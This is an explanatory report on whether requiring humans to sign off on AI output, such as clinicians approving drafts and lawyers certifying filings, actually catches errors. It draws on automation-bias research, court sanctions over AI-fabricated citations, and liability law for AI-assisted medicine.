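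A required signature probably doesn't explain why the workers caught the tool's mistakes, because the county's approval rule made it easier to agree with the tool. Workers could follow a mandatory label without anyone's permission, but had to persuade a supervisor if they disagreed with it. Even so, they declined to investigate a third of the cases with that label. The study is therefore good evidence that trained people with access to the raw facts can catch a tool's mistakes in real work, but very little evidence that requiring a signature makes them do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues also raise the question of how workers who have never done the job without the score would fare, which the study doesn't answer.

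### When does having to explain a decision help?

Psychologists have studied accountability for decades, mostly without computers. Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the early experiments, told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He said accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

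It also matters when people learn that they will have to justify their views. Tetlock writes that those who know before they see the evidence often engage in "preemptive self-criticism", looking for objections that a critic might raise. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how the person reached the decision than about which decision it was.

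These conditions rule out the easier ways of coping with scrutiny. People who know what their audience wants can supply it without thinking further, and people who have already taken a position can put their effort into defending it. In *Do the Right Thing*, which used a simulated meeting with the staff of several advertising agencies, accountability sometimes led participants to emphasise what the groups they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. A doctor employed by an insurer that wants fewer claims paid, or a nurse whose manager tracks agreement with an algorithm, also answers to an audience whose preferences are known.

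Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues brought accountability into research on automation. Their basic laboratory task shows the errors that accountability would have to prevent. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it in an average of 3.92 of six cases, even though the correct reading was in view. When it failed to announce an event, they missed an average of 2.44 of six, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Because the aid was usually right, the students who had it still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with 84 for the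 others.

In a later experiment (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which part of it they would have to justify. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have that effect. Wilkins, writing on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance. What people are accountable for matters just as much in a clinic, because one that tracks how quickly its doctors clear the inbox is holding them accountable for speed, even if their signatures are meant to show that they checked the drafts.

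The result did not carry over neatly to professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a similar study of airline pilots in a simulator, in which imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance. Differences appeared only when the researchers compared pilots by how accountable they already felt for their flying. That comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to report feeling accountable. Still, it suggests that an organisation can't count on creating the feeling by announcing a duty. Similarly, in a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing to users that the final decision was their responsibility did not help them resist a faulty AI, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. The Allegheny workers could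 also consult information beyond the score.

A routine signature meets few of Tetlock's conditions. The doctor in the ibuprofen example knows from the start that she is responsible, so the timing looks right, but she has little reason to expect that anyone will ask about this reply. If someone does, it will probably be after a patient has been harmed, when she will be under pressure to defend what she did. She also reads the AI's draft before forming her own view, and she has a ready justification for accepting it, which is that it looked reasonable. She deals with her clinic every day, and she knows it wants the inbox empty. Lawyers who sign court filings face a much more real threat of questions from a judge, and some still cite invented cases.

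A clinic could get closer to the laboratory conditions by announcing in advance that colleagues will pick approvals at random and ask the doctor to explain them. A doctor who signs 40 replies a day would have to explain about four a week if colleagues picked one in 50. She couldn't predict which ones they would pick or what they would think of them, and she would have to explain approvals as well as overrides. The scheme would take staff time, and the pilots' result is a reason to doubt that it would work as well on professionals as on students. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), which considers accountability as a remedy for spy agencies' failures, calls it "no panacea" and recommends careful field trials before any scheme is widely used. Some clinics have adopted part of this idea by requiring doctors to justify certain prescriptions in writing.

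### Rules that count on a human reviewer

Several laws treat human review as a safeguard in its own right. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. This duty is not yet in force, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type.

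In the United States, clinical decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets certain statutory conditions, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Most of these concern the data the software uses and the kind of advice it gives. The last is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

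The FDA, which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets that condition in guidance from January 2026. The software or its labelling should identify the data the tool needs and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the output should give the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to exclude such software, which fits the evidence that people need time to check.

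The agency is more relaxed about software that offers a single answer. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that recommends one specific antibiotic, for example, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. This may matter less than it seems, since the radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list of five. A more serious weakness is that the condition covers only what the maker intends and what the clinician can see. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but a product can meet the condition without anyone measuring how often clinicians reject its wrong recommendations. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds per case, as with PxDx, could have excellent documentation available and no time to read it.

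State insurance laws place the duty on the reviewer. California law has long required medical professionals to conduct "thorough, fair, and objective" reviews of claims, and the suit against Cigna relies on it, as Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports. Under a newer California statute, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, may deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona now requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgment. The Arizona wording is better. If a rule says only who must decide, an insurer could comply by having that person sign denials in bulk. Under either state's law, regulators can't determine from signed files alone whether an insurer is complying.

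### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm even when everyone obeys them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he cites evidence that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes, so requiring a human reviewer does little to make the algorithm safer. But the requirement reassures the officials deciding whether to adopt the algorithm. An agency can therefore adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits, and can avoid answering for that choice when the tool harms someone. Green calls this a loophole. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* makes a similar complaint about "procedural theater".

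Green's argument is about public agencies, but it also closely fits the FDA's exemption. Lawmakers excused some software from FDA review partly because they assumed clinicians would review its advice themselves. If clinicians accept wrong advice in practice as often as they do in experiments, nobody is doing the checking that lawmakers expected clinicians to do.

Poor review is better than none if the clinic would have used the AI's drafts anyway. The doctors in the simulated inbox fixed about a third of the faulty drafts, and without them all the errors would have gone out. But Green argues that the clinic might not have used the drafts without review, because few clinics would let an AI write to patients unsupervised, and the promise of a doctor's approval makes the product acceptable. Whether sign-off reduces harm therefore depends on how many errors the reviewers catch and how much riskier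 a tool the organisation adopts because it has reviewers. Suppose a clinic's own staff would make 10 serious errors in 1,000 replies, and an AI would make 24 in drafting the same number. If doctors catch a third of the AI's errors, 16 reach patients, six more than if staff had written the replies themselves. If they catch two thirds, only eight do.

The Allegheny workers are evidence that human oversight can catch a tool's mistakes. Some of the conditions for this are known, since reviewers need the raw facts, time, and the skill to judge a case without the tool. Green's argument is much weaker against rules that demand proof of these conditions than against rules that assume them. Green accepts that oversight might be a fair compromise if it worked, and wants agencies to show evidence that it does before they adopt an algorithm. For this evidence, regulators could ask organisations to plant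 errors in a tool's output and measure the share that reviewers catch. Organisations that want to use the tools would bear the cost, and some would probably decide that a tool needing that much supervision was not worth having.

The insurance cases suggest another reason to keep even a weak requirement. Cigna's promise that a doctor would evaluate the need for care gave the plaintiffs a commitment they could hold the company to. Without such a promise or law, a 1.2-second review would have broken no rule, and the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker claim to Cigna's internal documents. So a duty to review can lead to real accountability even if signing did not at the time. But the process is slow. The denials at issue date from 2022, and the trial is due at the end of 2027. The defendant is also the company, not the doctors who signed.

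## Why do lawyers still file AI errors under their own signatures?

Law comes close to a natural test of whether making professionals sign for their work gets them to check it. American lawyers were certifying their court filings in their own names decades before AI tools arrived, and judges could already fine them for careless ones. Lawyers also face opponents who have good reason to look for their mistakes. Yet judges keep finding invented cases in filings, which suggests that having to answer for their work is not enough to make lawyers check it.

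### What the signature certifies

On paper, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers filings in US federal civil cases, already forbids lawyers from signing work they haven't checked. A lawyer who presents a motion or brief certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law (or in a serious argument for changing it) and that its factual claims have evidence behind them. The lawyer must believe this after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so failing to research a point breaks the rule, but researching it properly and still getting it wrong does not. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc*, Judge Kearney (2026) explains that negligence is enough for a penalty, and that lawyers must at the very least read the authorities they rely on. They may use AI or an assistant to draft, but they can't delegate the duty to check. Kearney quotes an older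 description of the signer, who represents "that he personally has applied his own judgment".

Ontario's courts have a narrower and more explicit requirement. Since December 2024, a lawyer who files a factum (a written argument) has had to include a signed statement that the signer is satisfied that every authority listed in it is authentic. The statement covers whether a case exists, while the lawyer's general professional duties cover whether it supports the argument. In June 2026, a lawyer who had used AI-fabricated citations had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the profession there. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

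### 2,334 cases and no error rate

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court filings. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two thirds come from the United States, where court records are easier to search. A separate British list had 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

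These totals can't show how often lawyers file AI errors, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but didn't write about. It also includes people who represented themselves and had no law licence at risk.

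Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 1% of them contain an invented case, and courts address one in ten of those in a written decision. That produces 100 decisions. The next year lawyers file 400,000 such briefs, only 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts address one in five of those. That produces 400 decisions, four times as many as the year before, even though the error rate has halved.

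The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared. He credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks the problem is smaller than its publicity suggests. He may be right on both points, but the decline is hard to interpret. Judges may have stopped writing about such a familiar mistake, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Some cases also reach the database late. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to the software vendor Vaquill, so it gained 150 in about six weeks. That is more than the 117 dated to the fourth quarter, which suggests that some of the additions were older decisions and that the latest figures will grow.

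There is a much better estimate of invented citations in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. This kind of audit works because it starts from all the references, good and bad, whereas Charlotin's database of court decisions starts from the failures. The database therefore shows that a signature often fails to stop invented cases, but not how often it works, because a lawyer who finds a fake case and deletes it leaves no record.

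### Each signer relied on someone else

*Lifetime Well* shows how two lawyers can sign a filing that contains a false citation. The defendant had three business days to file a motion. Its lead lawyer gave work on the motion to a newly hired law clerk and asked the clerk to "double confirm" the citations. The clerk used AI without telling the firm. The lead lawyer accepted the clerk's assurance and signed. A local lawyer also signed, because she was not admitted to practise in that court and he had sworn to take responsibility for her filings. He later acknowledged he had not read the case law.

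The motion contained at least eight false citations. The opposing side flagged one, and the judge's staff found the eight. When the firm asked the clerk to account for each case, the clerk supplied a spreadsheet of explanations that two AI detectors rated as entirely AI-written. Such detectors make mistakes, but if these were right, the clerk had used AI both to produce the work and to check it.

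Both lawyers who signed could blame someone further down the line who should have done the reading. Judge Kearney rejected this defence because each signature certifies that the signer made an inquiry. He ordered the lead lawyer to pay $4,000 to a non-profit legal service provider, as Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports. The local lawyer paid nothing because he had admitted the fault and changed how he worked.

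A federal magistrate judge in Delaware reached a similar result. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, again local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

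Both decisions are reasonable as judgments of blame, since the local lawyers did not create the errors and they owned up. But courts require local counsel so that someone they know will vouch for an outsider's work, and a lawyer who receives a brief just before the deadline can do little more than sign it. If local counsel face no penalty when a brief they signed turns out to be false, they have less reason to insist on seeing it earlier.

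Other judges have been harder on people who sign without reading. In one case Kearney surveys, the lawyer who drafted the filing with ChatGPT paid $3,000, and the co-counsel who signed it paid $10,000. A Kansas judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 for signing filings with fabricated authorities in a patent case, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

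Kearney describes fines of $1,000 to $10,000 as routine. They are small compared with the value of the time needed to check a brief. If a lawyer believes that one unchecked brief in 200 will lead to a $5,000 fine, they would expect skipping the check to cost $25 on average, while reading thirty cases could take most of a day. Embarrassment probably deters lawyers more than fines do, and Kearney used it by having both lawyers send his decision and their new AI policies to legal organisations, with a request to pass them on to members. But he observes that violations persist despite repeated warnings from judges and wide public discussion.

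### The chair of the AI subcommittee

A lawyer who knows the risks of AI can still file its errors. In January 2026, a partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, who chaired its AI subcommittee, filed a brief with invented quotations and false accounts of court decisions. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the partner was also leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and had used it to help draft and condense his arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

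The other side pointed out the errors five days later. The next day, the partner filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but kept the claims. He then complained that his opponents should have raised the errors with him privately. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. She ordered him to explain, among other things, whether he had read the underlying opinions before filing the correction.

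In November, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. It did not require him to take an AI course, because he had already completed several and led the firm's internal training. His failure to check probably wasn't due to ignorance that AI tools invent things. According to Brinsa, he left the checking to colleagues and did not review their work. The doctors in the Pakistan trial also accepted wrong advice despite their AI training.

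The court spared the firm. Under Delaware's version of Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Will found that the firm's safeguards qualified. Its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. Rewarding precautions encourages firms to take them. But the policy had just failed to prevent errors by the person best placed to follow it. If courts look at whether a policy exists and not at how often it catches errors, a firm can protect itself by writing one and leave the penalty to whoever signs the filing.

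### Real cases that don't support the argument

Anyone with a legal database can check in seconds whether a case exists. Checking whether the case supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer, because somebody has to read the opinion and understand what the court decided. A clerk or a simple program can do the first check, but the second often needs a lawyer.

A citation to a real case can also pass a quick check when the case doesn't support the claim, because the name, court and date are genuine and a link leads to an actual opinion. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock* (Will, 2025), for instance, a litigant cited a real case for the idea that Delaware's Court of Chancery disfavours one side's attempts to halt the exchange of evidence. The case concerned a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find the quotation attributed to it in any case. The partner in *Leiske*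 cited a real decision for a general claim about the financial interests of company managers that appears nowhere in the decision.

His correction also made the remaining errors harder to detect. Anyone can expose an invented quotation by searching the opinion for the quoted words. Removing the quotation marks turns the sentence into a paraphrase, which a text search cannot prove false. Most of the errors Kearney's staff found in *Lifetime Well* were also of this harder kind: cited authorities that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were quoted inaccurately.

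Some AI errors don't involve citations, so software that checks citations won't catch them. In August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves dealt with one in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*. A patent lawyer had used an AI tool called Strongsuit to draft a reply brief, and the draft proposed a reading of the patent that contradicted his own client's position. He edited the draft but "jumped from section to section", missed the single page with the error and believed he had covered everything. He reported the mistake quickly, and the judge issued a warning without a penalty. By then the other side had spent time answering the unintended argument.

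This lawyer exercised judgment on most of the brief but none on one page, and he signed the whole document.

### Orders to disclose and certify AI use

Some judges have responded by requiring a further certificate. In *Dorsey v. Jones*, the magistrate Wright (2025) set typical terms. Anyone who uses generative AI for a filing must disclose it, name the tool and identify the passages it produced. They must also confirm that a human has reviewed those passages, that each citation is accurate and that each authority supports the point. In *An v. Archblock*, Will had already imposed a certification requirement through the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*. In a case described by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a magistrate ordered a self-represented plaintiff to certify any future AI use, even though his filings had shown no clear sign of invented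 material. Rules for whole court systems are appearing too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

Most of this repeats what Rule 11 already requires of lawyers. The partner in *Leiske* would probably have signed such a certificate in good faith, since he believed that colleagues had checked the citations. The lead lawyer in *Lifetime Well* could not have disclosed AI use that her clerk had hidden from her. A lawyer who wants to conceal AI use can leave the certificate out. Brinsa describes a federal government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not tell the court that the quotations came from an AI platform.

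The more useful part of these orders is the duty to identify which passages the AI wrote. The opponent and the judge then know where to look first, which helps even if the signer has been careless. A self-represented litigant may also learn from the order that AI tools invent cases. But marking a passage as AI-written invites suspicion, so lawyers who use AI carefully may be tempted to leave it unmarked.

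It is difficult to tell from the cases whether certificates reduce errors. Judges often impose them on people who have already been embarrassed by a mistake and might be more careful next time anyway. The fall in new cases during 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because AI tools improved over the same period. A fair test would compare similar courts with and without the requirement and audit a random sample of filings in each, including those nobody had complained about.

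### Tools that search real cases

A general chatbot can write a citation the way it writes any other sentence, by predicting plausible words, so it can produce a realistic name for a case that doesn't exist. Legal research companies try to prevent this with retrieval. Their software first searches a database of real cases and statutes for relevant passages, then gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them and links each claim to a source.

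Retrieval makes wholly invented cases less likely, but other errors remain. The search may return a case from the wrong state or one that a later court has overruled. The model may also misread a passage or cite a source that doesn't support its claim. A lawyer can catch an invented case in seconds, but usually has to read the source to find these other errors.

*Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues first released in 2024 and published in 2025, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, as UNC Law Library notes, compared with about 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Some questions were traps, such as one that asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised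 same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. The rates therefore don't describe everyday use, and the products have changed a great deal since.

In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published a newer test comparing three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The test included none of the commercial products from the Stanford study, so it doesn't show how much those had improved. Both tests graded the tools' answers without a lawyer's review, so they don't measure how many of the bad answers a lawyer would have caught before filing.

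*Lifetime Well* shows that lawyers still need to read the opinions they cite, even when they use database-backed tools. The clerk reported using Lexis+ AI and LexisNexis Protégé as the main research tools but may also have used a chatbot, so we can't confidently attribute the eight false citations to the Lexis products. Still, anyone with access to those products also had access to the real opinions.

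### The trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan six realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They randomly assigned the students to do each task with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses retrieval), with o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model without a legal database), or with no AI.

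Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity, which combines quality with the time taken, in five of the six tasks. Where the productivity gains were statistically significant, they ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview. o1-preview, which had no database, improved the depth of the students' analysis more clearly, but it also led to more fabricated material. Students with Vincent AI submitted about as much fabricated material as students without AI.

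This is some of the best evidence that the choice of tool affects how many errors get through. Students in all three conditions had the same training and the same reasons to be careful, and no group had to sign anything extra, yet the amount of fabricated material differed. The trial can't show why. Vincent AI may have given students fewer false citations, or its links may have helped them find the false ones. It also differed from o1-preview in more than its database. Students with no client and no judge may check less than practising lawyers do, and newer versions have long since replaced both products. The trial graded work students did with the tools, whereas a separate Minnesota trial tested how law students reasoned later without them.

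### Another signature or an easier check?

A partner with thirty citations to check and an hour before the deadline has two minutes for each, which is enough to confirm that every case exists. If reading the relevant part of an opinion takes ten minutes, checking the content of all thirty takes five hours, and signing an additional certificate doesn't give her more time. But if the brief comes with each cited passage highlighted beside the sentence that relies on it, she may be able to compare the two in a couple of minutes and finish in time. She would still have to open the full opinion where the passage seemed insufficient or out of context.

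After being caught filing AI errors, some lawyers have made their filings easier to check. The local lawyer in *Lifetime Well* now receives filings at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of every authority they cite. Langham (2026) describes a firm that, after its own AI errors, required a PDF of the judicial opinion behind every quotation. An invented case has no opinion to attach, so whoever assembles the file should discover the problem even without reading anything. For real cases, the attachment only makes checking faster, and a hurried lawyer can still attach the PDFs without opening them.

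The case for easier verification therefore rests on sound reasoning and indirect evidence, such as the Allegheny call workers who caught wrong scores with the original records in front of them. A direct experiment would be simple. Researchers could give lawyers the same brief with planted errors, ask some to sign an extra certificate, show others the cited passages beside the text, and count the errors each group found. The planted errors should include real cases that do not support the argument, because almost any method of checking would look good if all the cases were invented.

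Without waiting for the result, courts could ask lawyers to set out the exact passage behind each claim. A certificate helps only if the signer has done the work, but the opponent and the judge's staff could quickly check the passages themselves. That would raise the chance of getting caught and make it riskier to sign a brief unread. It would not have helped the patent lawyer who skipped a page, because his mistake was about his own client's position and there was no outside source to compare it with. Only someone who knew the case and read the whole brief could have found it.

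## Who is liable when approved AI advice causes harm?

A judge can fine a lawyer for an invented citation even if nobody loses a case over it. A patient harmed by AI advice that a doctor approved needs compensation, and could seek it from the doctor, the hospital or clinic that provided the tool, or the company that made it. How much each pays depends on malpractice law, product liability law and the contracts between them. These laws and contracts also affect whether doctors dare to disagree with the tool.

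### Malpractice, product liability and contracts

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in both the United States and Germany, a patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A doctor breaches this duty by failing to do what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, so approving an AI's mistake isn't automatically malpractice. If the ibuprofen draft overlooks a kidney result in the patient's file, her lawyer can argue that a careful doctor would have looked, but the doctor has a better defence if another hospital never sent the result. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent, for example by giving a junior doctor 300 scans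 to approve in an hour.

Product liability concerns the tool more than anyone's conduct. The patient has to show that the product was defective, for example in its design or warnings, and under strict liability doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. But American courts have often treated software as a service, which these rules don't cover. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a drug or medical device can also usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, adds that it is hard to prove what caused an error when nobody can see how the software reached its answer.

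*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020), which covers the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold developers liable. That may be changing in the United States. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

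Contracts determine which business ends up paying. A vendor's licence may leave every final decision to the clinician or cap what the vendor owes. It may also include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes a hospital, Mobile Infirmary, that settled with a dead patient's family and then tried to recover the money from Quest, the company running its laboratory. A Quest employee had allegedly cancelled the patient's blood tests. The hospital lost because the contract did not clearly require Quest to pay a share when both were at fault. The case did not involve AI, but errors in approved AI advice often involve shared fault, so a hospital with a similarly worded AI contract could also fail to recover its money.

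### The heart-screening case in Alabama

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court considered how far a licence protects a software company in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. A clinic in Albertville offered up to 31 screening tests under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the reports. Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care".

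Joshua Sampson, 29, went to the clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. HeartWise's report labelled his heart ultrasound normal. His mother said a nurse practitioner then told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. Less than three weeks later, he died of a different congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died.

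His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge rejected all her claims without a trial, but the Supreme Court revived several of them:

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Rejected | Revived |
| Clinic | Revived | Rejected |
| Doctors | Revived | Not alleged |

The licence was only one reason the negligence claim against HeartWise failed. The licence made HeartWise responsible for supplying the software, entering the data correctly and returning the report. The widow had accused the company of misreading her husband's tests and failing to refer him to a cardiologist, but interpreting tests and making referrals were the doctors' responsibilities. The court agreed that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, but the widow had no evidence that the data were wrong or the software's rules were faulty. Her own medical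 expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme meant for people in their fifties. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but her original complaint had not said so. She also conceded that Alabama's malpractice statute, which governs claims about medical care, did not apply to HeartWise.

The fraud claim against HeartWise survived because of the company's advertising. The widow alleged that HeartWise had promised to detect hidden heart disease, and the court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the company's website had helped persuade her husband to go. The negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors survived because these defendants had never asked the trial judge to reject them.

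HeartWise's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This helped the company against complaints about diagnosis, but did not protect it from a claim about its own promises to patients, so Bettelheim's article is too simple when it says that the developer escaped liability because of the licence. The court did not decide whether a patient could win a properly argued claim that screening software was badly designed. It also did not find anyone liable, because it sent the surviving claims back to the lower court.

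### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and that this protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

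In 2024, Tom Lawton, a British doctor, and colleagues described a common arrangement in which an AI recommends a treatment and the clinician does little more than check that it makes sense. They warned that these clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", people who absorb the legal consequences of a recommendation they don't sufficiently understand or control. They favoured giving clinicians a different role over asking them to check harder.

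The two ideas fit the junior doctor with an hour for 300 scans well, but fit the Alabama clinic less well, since its doctors could have read the ultrasound images or chosen a different test. Some evidence suggests that people lean towards blaming the doctor. Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted in Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, note that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

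### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Legal scholars worried at first that doctors would avoid AI because juries would punish them for following unusual advice from a computer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this assumption about juries on about 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every story. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

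Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Group | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Non-standard dose, as AI advised | Non-standard dose, against AI advice |
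|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose therefore got a lower rating than one who followed it. The American replication showed the same pattern but much weaker effects (0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for giving the standard dose). In the German groups, doctors who followed the AI also got higher average ratings for either dose, but some of the differences could have been due to chance.

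Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law is unlikely to hold back medical AI and may encourage its use. The same result is a problem for anyone who relies on doctors to reject the AI's mistakes, because disagreeing with it made doctors look less reasonable in most of these comparisons.

A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people for a judgment closer to a verdict. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the participants were 1,334 adults living in the United States. They read about two radiologists who were being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, while in the other four the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too. Some participants also learned how often the AI made errors.

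According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case when no AI was involved. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. Bettelheim's November 2026 article on doctors who disagree with AI covers the same experiment and puts that last figure at 72.9% for the brain bleed and 78.7% for the chest case, a missed lung cancer.

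When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third. Bernstein thinks many people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. A defence lawyer could therefore help a client by presenting the tool's error rate, if the hospital or vendor has measured it.

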